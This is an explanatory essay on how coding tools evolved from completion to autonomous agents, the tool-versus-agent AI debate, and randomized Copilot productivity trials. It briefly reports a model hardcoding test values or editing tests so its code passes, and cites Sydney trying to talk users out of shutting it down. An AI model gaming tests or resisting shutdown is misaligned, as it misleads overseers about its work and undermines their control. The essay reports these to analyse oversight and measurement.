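# What coding assistants and coding agents show about the usefulness of AI without autonomy

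## How coding assistants work and how they became agents

AI coding tools help people write software using a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. They fall into four kinds. Code completion suggests the next words or lines as a developer types. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation, but the developer has to apply the code. An interactive agent searches, edits and runs code itself while the developer watches and approves. An autonomous agent takes a task, works unattended and returns finished changes for review.

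They reached the market in roughly that order between 2021 and 2025. The sequence is relevant to a dispute dating from 2012 about whether a "tool AI", which computes and presents answers while a person decides and acts, can be nearly as useful as an AI that acts. Programmers have now worked with both kinds, often in the same editor and on the same project.

### From a bug report to a release

Writing code is only part of making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 paper by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, describes the steps a code change usually goes through. An invented example illustrates them.

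A web shop customer complains that changing the quantity in the basket applied a ten-euro voucher a second time. Someone at the shop records this as an issue, an entry on the project's list of faults and requested features. The project keeps this list on a platform such as GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and coordinate their work. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate version of the code that she can change without affecting her colleagues' work. She finds the fault, changes the code in her editor and saves the result as a commit, a set of related changes with a short description, which the team can reverse later.

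When the fix is ready, she opens a pull request so that others can inspect the changes before they join the main code. A colleague reviews them, perhaps asks for revisions, and merges them. Later, the team packages the main code, including this fix and others, as a release, which is a numbered version with a list of changes.

### One bug, four kinds of tool

Suppose the fault is in the function that recalculates the basket. The function subtracts the discount from a total that has already been discounted.

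With code completion, the developer does nearly everything. She reads the customer's complaint, works out which file contains the bug, opens it and puts the cursor on the faulty line. The model receives the contents of that file, and GitHub's Copilot also receives some material from related files, according to MyBroadband's *GitHub launches Copilot programming assistant* (2022). The model returns a continuation, which might be one line that computes the total from full prices or the whole function. She accepts it, changes it or keeps typing. The model doesn't receive the complaint unless she writes it into the file as a comment, and it doesn't receive the results when she runs the code.

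A chat assistant can help earlier. She pastes in the complaint and the function and asks what is wrong, and the reply may explain the double subtraction, offer a corrected version and suggest a test. But a chatbot in a browser sees only what she pasted, so if the fault is in a file she left out, it can give a fluent answer that misses the problem. Chat inside the editor reduces this problem by giving the model direct access to the project's code. GitHub (2023) also tied chat to the debugger in Visual Studio, one of Microsoft's editors, so that developers could ask for help when their program hit an error. Either way, she still has to apply the code, run the program, check the basket and, if the total is still wrong, report the result and ask again.

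With an interactive agent, the developer types the complaint into a panel in the editor and asks for a fix. The agent searches the project, opens the files it finds, proposes an edit and asks to run the tests. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) describes how an early version kept the developer in charge. She can see every tool the agent uses, must approve commands to the computer's terminal before they run, and can undo the last edit. She can also correct a proposed command before it runs, according to the March release notes (GitHub, 2025). Once satisfied, she makes the commit and opens the pull request herself.

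With an autonomous agent, she assigns the issue to the software as she would to a colleague and turns to other work. According to GitHub's launch post for Copilot's coding agent, the agent then boots a virtual machine (a temporary computer in a data centre), copies the project onto it, searches the code and saves its work as commits to a draft pull request. If the customer attached a screenshot of the basket, the model can use that too. When the agent finishes, it tags her for review, and it makes further changes in response to her comments on the pull request.

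GitHub restricts the agent, which can write only to branches it created and reach only a short list of websites. The automated workflows that build and deploy the shop do not start until a person approves them. The developer who requested the pull request cannot approve it, so if the shop requires reviews, someone else must approve it.

| Kind of tool | What the model receives | What comes back | Who runs the code | Who picks the next step |
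|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | The open file and some related code | A line or a function | The developer | The developer, at every line |
| Chat assistant | The conversation, plus pasted code or, inside an editor, the project | An explanation and a piece of code | The developer | The developer, at every reply |
| Interactive agent | The request, an outline of the project, and whatever its searches and tests return | Edits across several files | The agent, after approval | The agent, while the developer watches |
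| Autonomous agent | The issue, a full copy of the project, and whatever its searches and tests return | A pull request | The agent, on its own machine | The agent, until review |

The tools also cover different parts of the process from writing code to releasing it. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, completion helps only with writing code. Interactive agents write code, edit files, and give some help with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. People handle the release in all three cases.

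### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. In an agent, other software, which developers call the harness, does that for it. The harness gives the model its tools, feeds back the results and keeps this loop going. For the web shop, the loop would run like this.

1. Read the task. The harness sends the model a prompt. In Copilot's agent mode, according to Nikolic, this contains the developer's request, a summary of the project's structure (the full code would take up too much room), facts about the machine such as its operating system, and a description of each tool.
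2. Search the files. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, for example a search for "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. To read a file, the model has to give its location and a range of lines. If the file is longer than that, the harness supplies an outline of it, and the model can ask for another part.
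3. Edit. The model returns a change to the basket function, and the harness applies it.
4. Run the tests. These are small programs that check other code. One might fill a basket, apply the voucher, change the quantity and compare the total with the right answer.
5. Read the errors. The harness passes the test output back to the model, which is what developers mean by execution feedback. Say the basket is now correct, but a test for gift cards fails because that part of the shop relied on the old stored total.
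6. Revise. With the error message now in its prompt, the model proposes a second edit, and the tests run again.
7. Stop. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message in place of another tool request, when a time limit runs out, or when the developer steps in.

The last step is the least well defined. In a comparison of its two agents, GitHub (2025) describes agent mode as looping "until green", meaning until every test passes. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about these tools, gives a looser description, in which the agent continues until it reaches something like "done" or gets stuck, and then a skilled person reviews the work and usually has to prompt it again. How much a passing result shows depends heavily on what the tests cover. If nobody at the shop ever wrote a test that changes the quantity after applying a voucher, all the tests passed before the agent began, and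 passing them at the end doesn't show whether the problem with the customer's ten euros is fixed. GitHub warned that without good test coverage both of its agents would "fly blind".

Much of what separates an agent from a chat assistant therefore lies outside the model. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot's completion and chat with OpenHands, an open-source agent. OpenHands ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which participants could also choose for Copilot's chat panel, so the same model could work as either a chat assistant or an agent.

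The harness is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute the arrival of coding agents largely to recent advances in the models. Nikolic reports that agent mode improved markedly in early tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also that the team spent much of its development time rewording tool descriptions so that models would use the tools correctly. Because models and harnesses improved together, it is hard to credit either alone with what agents can do.

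Because the loop can call the model many times for one request from the developer, agent mode was slower than simpler editing and used up a subscriber's quota faster. Nikolic advised against using it for small, well-defined changes.

### From Copilot to cloud agents

GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It suggested whole lines or functions and ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for an agent. Copilot went on general sale on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, HISTORY.com, 2025), and developers soon began asking it about unfamiliar code and stubborn errors.

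Coding assistants added chat to the editor during 2023. GitHub announced the plan in March, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a limited test version for businesses on 20 July. GitHub (2023) then extended the test to individual subscribers, who could use the chat to explain code, help with bugs and suggest security fixes. Demirer and colleagues say that chat became available in both Copilot and Cursor, a rival editor, in September 2023.

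Agents soon followed. *Agentic Much?*, a study of the traces that agents leave in public projects, dates their emergence as a category of tool to the first half of 2025. GitHub opened its agent mode to early testers on 6 February (GitHub, 2025). Two autonomous agents appeared within days of each other in May. The first was OpenAI's Codex, a cloud service that could work on several tasks in parallel (Neowin, *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent*, 2025). GitHub released a public preview of its Copilot coding agent on 19 May (GitHub, 2025) and opened it to all paying subscribers on 25 September (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

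By late 2026 the newer kinds had not replaced the older ones. A notice about retiring old models, in GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*, still lists code completion, chat, inline edits and agent mode. GitHub has renamed its autonomous product the "cloud agent". According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can now start on a schedule or when someone files an issue, so the voucher complaint could trigger it before any developer has read the complaint.

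OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), posted on the company's developer forum on 30 September, announced agents that keep working after the user closes the laptop and that the user can steer from a phone. In November, *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese daily 自由時報, reported that this service was now part of ChatGPT's website, where people can start a project from scratch without connecting a GitHub account. Many other tools are available besides those from these two companies. *AI coding agents in 2026* (OpenChamber, 2026), a guide by the makers of one of the products, covers 36 tools, some of which run an agent while others only provide a new interface for someone else's agent.

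### Agency and autonomy

As coding assistants became agents, both their agency and their autonomy changed, and the two are easily confused. Agency here means that a system chooses and carries out its own next steps towards an assigned goal. Autonomy means how long and how freely it does so before a person steps in.

The move from chat to interactive agents added agency. In the web shop, the agent began deciding which file to open and which test to run, as the developer had done before. The further move to autonomous agents left the loop much the same but changed the supervision. In GitHub's comparison of its two products, the developer watches the edits continuously with agent mode and checks the work at the pull request with the coding agent. So a system can have a good deal of agency with very little autonomy, as an interactive agent does when the developer must approve every command.

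Autonomy also comes in degrees, and settings can change it without any change to the model. When agent mode first appeared, Nikolic listed automatic approval of chosen terminal commands among the planned features. Switching that on lets the same agent work longer without stopping for approval. Other limits reduce autonomy. According to its 2026 documentation, GitHub caps each cloud agent session at 59 minutes and confines it to one project, one branch and one pull request per task.

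For this reason, the same product can be used as an interactive or an autonomous agent. Demirer and colleagues observe that a developer using Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code can go back and forth with the agent over small steps, or hand over a larger task and wait for the pull request. They think the distinction depends more on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it than on the technology. Being able to steer a cloud task from a phone blurs the distinction further, since a developer can leave an agent alone for an hour and then start directing it line by line.

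Researchers who sort tools by brand name therefore disagree about how to classify them, most clearly in the case of Cursor. Chen and colleagues class it as a "copilot", which offers completion and chat but can't act on its own. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also groups it with the assistants that work inside an editor. *Agentic Much?* (2026) names it as an example of a highly autonomous agent, while Demirer and colleagues describe it as an agent that works under the developer's supervision. Cursor added features over these years, so each label may have fitted some version of it. But a study that compares "assistants" with "agents" could put Cursor in either group, so what its users let it do during the study period matters more than its name.

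## What the arguments for tool AI and agent AI predict about programming

The dispute about tool AI began with a charity review. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent. The arguments in this dispute have different implications for how useful code completion, chat and agents should be, though the people who made them were not thinking of code editors.

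### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought they could separate the two in nearly all modern software, so he expected advanced AI to be a tool by default. He thought it would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" in that form.

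In programming, the calculation is working out the fix, and a chat assistant can use the same model as an agent to do that. The developer can then paste the corrected function into a file in a few seconds. On this view, chat assistants should provide most of the benefit and improve as models improve, and agents should mainly add convenience.

A fixed data set can leave out information that a tool needs. In the web shop, the gift card problem came to light only when the tests ran. Karnofsky's answer to this kind of objection was that a tool that needs more data can explain what to collect and why, and a person can collect it. He also allowed the tool a preset list of simple, safe actions for gathering data, and he thought people could drop particular review steps once these had proved reliable. A chat assistant that asks the developer to run a test and paste in the error works much as he described.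 The extra work for the developer depends on how often the assistant has to ask.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed programming more directly a year earlier, in an exchange of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, argued that anyone could turn a prediction program into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. He expected rival teams to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people, and to use early systems as programmers, since software teams are always short of talent. Karnofsky agreed that competition would push teams to cut the waiting, but didn't think this very relevant. He bet that developers would ask an AI for improvements and consider them, and let it act only once they were very confident that this was safe.

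Tallinn's master program closely resembles what developers now call a harness, though building one takes more work than "trivial" suggests, given how long GitHub's team spent rewording tool descriptions. Karnofsky's prediction was only partly right. GitHub did start with suggestions and later added an agent that asked before running commands. But developers let agents act before they were very confident in the models, while the agents still made plenty of mistakes, and relied on separate branches, restricted machines and review to limit the damage.

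### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied within a few months. Ben West, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), summarises two of Yudkowsky's points, that tool AI is "nontrivial" and that it isn't obvious people should or will develop AI this way.

Yudkowsky disputed the claim that software normally advises people. He pointed to software that people rarely notice, such as the programs that reallocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mix without consulting anyone. He argued that programs that consult people seem typical only because people notice them, and that human advice usually takes too much effort to get or helps too little. If he is right, coding tools should gradually stop asking developers questions, starting with those they nearly always answer with a yes.

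Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a very capable system's advice. If such a system proposes a DNA sequence that should produce a cancer-curing protein, biologists may have no way to confirm the prediction. A developer who receives a change across forty files has a milder version of this problem. She can approve it without understanding it, so her control over the last step may be less useful than it seems. Unlike the biologists, she can easily run the code and see what happens, but an agent can do that too.

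Yudkowsky had already objected in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to plan what to find out and how to think about it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of this part of the review, includes the passage. Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it failed to address his comparison with ordinary software. Another writer later made a similar argument in more detail.

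### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

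1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the human share of the delay. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so better software can at most double the system's speed.

Suppose a developer needs five rounds with a chat assistant to fix a bug. In each round, the model takes one minute to answer, and the developer takes five minutes to apply the answer, run the tests and report back. The fix takes 30 minutes, 25 of which are the developer's work, so even a model that answered instantly would make it only 1.2 times as fast. An agent that took one minute to answer and one minute to run the tests would finish the five rounds in ten minutes without her. Gwern therefore expects the gain from removing the person to grow as AI improves.

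But this calculation holds the number of rounds fixed. A better model might get the fix right the first time. The chat assistant would then need six minutes and the agent two, so the agent would save four minutes instead of twenty. Better models could therefore reduce the agent's advantage on any given bug. They could also lead developers to hand over bigger jobs, which would again take many rounds, so the agent's advantage depends partly on what people ask it to do. Amdahl's law also applies to agents, because review and release still take human time, and the pressure to shorten those steps grows as agents write code faster.

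Gwern supports the argument with the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and since then people have contributed little beyond preparing openings. If programming follows the same path, developers' interventions will at some point do more harm than good. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, while a developer often has to decide what the software should do.

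Gwern also argues that drivers want to reach their destination without driving, and that good directions are only a substitute for that. Gwern expects people to choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse, although regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

### Gwern's argument about intelligence

Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system better at finding answers, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, which outside resources to consult and which experiment to try next. One example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself.

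A short proof accompanies the examples. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Developers using GitHub's early agent mode still had to decide for themselves when not to use it, because it was a slow and expensive way to make a small change.

This argument leads to predictions about both using and training models. In use, the same model should fix more bugs if it can search the project and run the tests. In training, a model that practises on tasks and sees real test results should learn to write better code, even if people later use it only for chat. If so, a chat assistant from 2026 may be better partly because the model acted as an agent during training, and comparing chat assistants with agents would miss that benefit of agency.

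However, Gwern's idea of an action is so broad that it includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Modern language models are built around it. By that standard even Copilot's first completions involved agency, although the developer still decided what went into her code. For coding tools, the actions that matter to the dispute are those outside the model, such as searches, edits and test runs.

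### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), separates intelligence from agency. Just as a forklift would let him lift more than a much stronger athlete can, he argues, a person or an AI agent can use a language model's intelligence by directing it. The model gets most of that intelligence by learning to predict existing data. Labs could not train on that scale if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every step. In the comments, Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5 goes into the basic predictor, with a light "adapter" on top that makes it a useful chatbot.

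Barak sees agents as a specialised use of a general predictor, so completion, chat and agents should all improve when the underlying model does, and developers should be able to turn a chat model into an agent with fairly little extra work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this view, since it could power both Copilot's chat and the OpenHands agent. Barak doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop.

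But the share of computation doesn't measure the share of usefulness, since a forklift's controls are a small part of the machine and it can't lift anything without them. Barak's estimate is also from 2023, before labs trained models heavily on agent tasks. One commenter agreed that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but added that people can easily turn the result into an agent and that competition pushes them to do it. Barak didn't object, so he and Gwern disagree more about where agents' ability comes from than about whether people will build them.

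### What "needed agency" can mean

Suppose a team produces more software after switching from chat to agents. Someone who concludes that the gain "needed agency" could mean any of these claims:

- Necessity: the team could not have done the work without agents.
- Effort: the team could have done it, but with far more human work.
- Preference: the team could have done it about as easily, but developers liked agents better or companies marketed them better.

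Taken literally, the necessity claim is nearly always false in programming, because a patient person can run every search the model generates and paste in the results, as the harness would, until the task is done. The exceptions are jobs with tight deadlines or too many steps for a person to relay. Training is one exception, because a model may need so many attempts to learn from test results that nobody could paste them all in. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore strongest for training and weaker for use, where a person can give the model the same information more slowly.

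The effort claim covers Amdahl's law and Tallinn's point about waiting time. Researchers can test it by measuring how many minutes of a developer's time each finished task takes, at equal quality. In extreme cases it amounts to a claim of necessity, because nobody will do a job that needs a hundred hours of copying and pasting. To support the preference claim, a study would have to find that people choose agents even when the agents save no effort and produce no better code. Sales figures can't distinguish between these claims, because agents could sell well if any of them were true.

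Karnofsky said that tools would be extraordinarily useful, which is a weaker claim than saying they would be as useful as agents. His claim would be consistent with agents saving programmers a modest amount of effort compared with tools, but a very large saving would be strong evidence against the idea that a tool can be nearly as useful as an agent.

### Five changes at once

Between 2022 and 2026, models became stronger, tools gained access to whole projects, and models began to receive execution feedback. Agents also began to work unattended, and labs began to train models on agent tasks. To find out how much each change contributed, researchers would have to vary it while holding the others fixed.

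| What changed | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Stronger models | An older and a newer model in the same tool, with the same permissions |
| Access to the whole codebase | One chat model that sees only pasted code, against the same model with search across the project |
| Execution feedback | One model with full access to the code, with and without the test results |
| Unattended running | One agent that stops for approval at each step, against the same agent left alone until review |
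| Training on agent tasks | Two versions of one model, with and without this training, both used only for chat |

Only unattended running is a change in autonomy, because a chat assistant can also use a stronger model, search the project and get test results from a person. To study execution feedback, it would be useful to add a version in which a person relays the results. If that works as well as an automatic loop, the model needed the information and the loop only saved labour. Parts of this comparison are easiest to run on benchmarks, where researchers can hold the model fixed. Outsiders can rarely test the effect of training, since labs seldom release versions of a model that differ only in their training.

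Even clean comparisons of the five changes may not give effects that add up, because the value of one change can depend on another. Suppose a task has ten steps, each has to succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. The value of letting a model run unattended therefore depends on how reliable the model is. Measuring all such interactions would mean testing 32 combinations, with each change either present or absent.

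Training on agent tasks can also distort the measurements. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In agentic coding environments, the model sometimes returned the exact values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, or changed the test to match its code. The supplement attributes this to training methods that reward undetected cheating. Researchers who compare systems by counting passing tests could mistake such cheating for a benefit of agency, so they need tests that the model can't see or edit.

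### Whether an agent that asks permission is still a tool

There is a good case that GitHub's early agent mode was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it ran no terminal command until the developer agreed. Karnofsky allowed tools to take preset safe actions, which could include reading files. Automatically approving a command that only runs the tests naturally extends his idea that people could drop reliable review steps.

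The first argument for the opposite case is that the model directs the work, even when a developer approves each step. Karnofsky's tool shows the user an action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. A coding agent usually proposes one next step, which the developer can approve, correct or refuse. By then the model has already chosen what to investigate and in what order. Gwern also warns that the more people trust a system, the less they check its answers, so approval can become a formality without anyone changing a setting. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress on saying precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion achieves.

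Whether Karnofsky or Gwern seems to have won the argument can depend on what the systems are called. If most of the gain comes from systems that ask permission at every step, people can credit Karnofsky by calling them tools or Gwern by calling them agents. A more informative approach is to measure how much of the gain remains when a person approves every step.

### How forum writers have scored the predictions

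Readers disputed Karnofsky's prediction from the start. A 2012 comment under *Objection 2* pointed to driverless cars and high-frequency trading and predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Karnofsky later changed his mind on a related question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published by the funder Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried about AI's values. He no longer believed that the experts had such a strong reason for their lack of worry. His change of mind about the experts doesn't settle how useful tools can be.

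On 8 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, West asked forum readers to score the predictions. JP Addison answered the next day that both sides were "fairly wrong". Addison said that single systems could do many more things than the tool camp had expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic", though Addison expected this to change. Habryka disagreed the same day, noting that these models imitate people and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. RobertM, also on 9 April, thought the distinction was confused. He argued that if an AI's plans are good enough to steer events, it hardly matters for safety whether the AI or a person carries them out.

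On 10 April the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sided with the institute and wrote that development was heading towards agents by default. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning the models into agents as fast as possible.

Addison's description fitted the chatbots of early 2023 but was out of date by 2025, when interactive and autonomous coding agents reached the market. Kokotajlo had also said in April 2023 that he would count himself very wrong if, five years later and without a coordinated slowdown, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither take long series of actions without people nor learn as they went. Coding agents now take long series of actions unattended, so he has already avoided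 that outcome.

That supports Kokotajlo and Gwern on what people would build. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because none of these commenters compared how much people could do with a tool and an agent built on the same model. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says the labs are interested in agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Both could be true whether agents save developers a lot of work or very little.

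## Randomized trials of code completion and chat

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a tool, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. Several teams tested code completion and chat this way between 2022 and 2024, comparing developers who had AI help with developers who had none. Their results therefore show how useful the tools were without agency, but not how agents built on the same models would have performed.

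### The web server experiment

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran the best-known early trial in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. Copilot then offered only code completion and ran on OpenAI's Codex model. The researchers hired 95 programmers, most of them from India and Pakistan, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to a control group, which could still search the web.

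Each programmer had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a web page and returns the right reply. Everyone could see the twelve tests that the program had to pass, and was timed until their first version that passed them all. A programmer who finished within half an hour earned $160, and one who needed more than two and a half hours earned $20.

The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments, ran from 21% to 89%. Copilot therefore almost certainly helped on this task, but the trial was too small to show whether it saved a fifth of the time or most of it.

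The task also suited the tool because the instructions were complete, the program was short and of a very common kind, and nobody had to understand existing code or satisfy a reviewer. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and commentary on AI programming, found that this exercise produced the most repeated productivity figure among the sources it reviewed.

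### Field experiments at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at three companies. The companies had run the experiments while deciding how widely to adopt Copilot. The tool was again mainly code completion, in the versions available from September 2022 to late 2023.

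In September 2022, Microsoft emailed about half of 1,746 developers an invitation to use Copilot. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but the company ended the experiment in early May because the control group wanted Copilot too. Accenture, a consulting firm, ran its experiment with 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023. About 60% of the invited group tried Copilot. The third company, an electronics manufacturer that the paper doesn't name, invited all its participating developers in random order over about six weeks.

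Many of the invited developers never used Copilot, so comparing invited with uninvited developers would understate its effect on users. The researchers corrected for this. For example, if half of the invited group uses a tool and the whole group completes 13% more work than the control group, the users must be completing about 26% more. The researchers also gave extra weight to weeks when Copilot adoption differed most between the two groups.

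They estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3 = 26.08 ± 20.2

The interval runs from about 6% to 46%. A developer who completed 50 pull requests a year would complete 53 at the low end and 73 at the high end. Demirer and colleagues' later estimate of 36% for code completion, based on GitHub records, falls within this range.

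The same calculation for each company shows how much the result depends on combining them.

| Experiment | Estimated rise in pull requests | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| All three | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero, and its experiment gets about 64% of the weight in the combined figure because more precise experiments are weighted more heavily. The researchers also report a fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it would lower the combined figure to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI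 Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), an earlier write-up put the rise at 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* later appeared in *Management Science* with the original 26.08%, and its abstract now adds that results vary across the experiments. Overall, the evidence that there was an increase is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

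A pull request is also an imperfect measure of work, since one can add a new feature and another correct a typo. There was also some reason to doubt the quality of the code. Developers at Accenture built their code (turned it into a program that can run) nearly twice as often, but the proportion of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have been accepting suggestions and building the program to see whether they worked. The researchers had build data only from Microsoft and Accenture, and the fall in the success rate across the two companies could have been due to chance.

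### Why the laboratory figure is higher

The 56% from the laboratory is a reduction in time, while the 26% from the field experiments is an increase in output. Someone who takes 71 minutes instead of 161 can write 2.26 times as many servers per hour, an increase of 126%. Completing 26% more pull requests in the same working hours means spending about 21% less time on each. On either scale, the field result is less than half the laboratory result, although people often say it is about half.

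One reason is that developers spend much of their time on work other than coding. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which developers spent 21% of their time coding and much of the rest on email and working with colleagues. Suppose Copilot cut coding time by 56% and changed nothing else. In every 100 hours of work, the 21 hours of coding would shrink to about 9, so the same work would take about 88 hours. Output would rise by only 13%, well within the field interval. For output to rise by 26%, coding would have to take up about 37% of the working week. The two results are therefore compatible even if Copilot was as helpful on real code as on the toy server.

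Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot suits some coding tasks less well, and that developers may spend only part of the time they save on more coding. Their estimate also counts everyone who tried the tool as a user, including people who soon stopped using it. The freelancers, by contrast, had a financial incentive to work quickly, and only for a single sitting.

Michels and colleagues see a wider pattern in which effects shrink as researchers measure more of the job. They mention a 2025 trial by the research group METR that found a 19% slowdown. They conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even hinders, on old and complicated projects. None of the studies they collected was designed to test this.

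Completion is also limited by how much time people spend coding. If it only helps them write code, which takes 21% of their time, then even instant coding would raise output by just 27%. This is Amdahl's law again, but here the limit comes from the small share of the job that the tool helps with, so it would also apply to an agent that only wrote code.

### A harder task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues tested three AI features on 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024. The first completed code, the second adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third let engineers describe a change in words and then accept or reject the model's version. All three were internal Google tools, and none could take a series of steps by itself.

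The engineers received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that records messages from a made-up product, update the tests and get them all to pass. This task was closer to ordinary work than the toy server task, because the engineers had to search the company's code and understand what was already there.

Engineers with the AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. If the features had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, the researchers estimated that the features reduced the time by 21%. But the 95% interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

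Paradis and colleagues note that their estimate is in line with Cui and colleagues' 26%. The two are even closer in the same units, since taking 21% less time per task allows about 27% more tasks per hour. But Google timed a single coding task, while the field experiments counted everything developers completed over weeks. If coding takes 21% of the week, a 21% saving on it would raise total output by only about 5%. The Google task included reading and testing, so it may represent more than 21% of the job. Both intervals are wide, though, so the close agreement may still be partly luck.

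### Who gained most

The first two trials suggest that less experienced developers gain more. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with fewer years of experience benefited more from Copilot, though that pattern fell just short of statistical significance. At Microsoft, developers with less than the median time at the company increased their pull requests by 39%, compared with 13% for those who had been there longer. Developers at junior job levels increased theirs by 40%, and those at senior levels by 7%. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot and keep using it.

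These differences can't be reliably distinguished from chance in the Microsoft data, even though they look large. If there were no true difference, a gap at least as large as the one by length of service would appear about 21% of the time, and one at least as large as the gap by job level about 13% of the time. Google's estimates showed larger gains for senior engineers, but they are almost no evidence of a real difference. None of the trials establishes that juniors gained most from completion, though they may well have.

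People who code more may also have gained more. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among freelancers who programmed for more hours a day, and Google's results showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues suggest that checking and correcting the model's code took a lot of time, which favours people who work with code all day.

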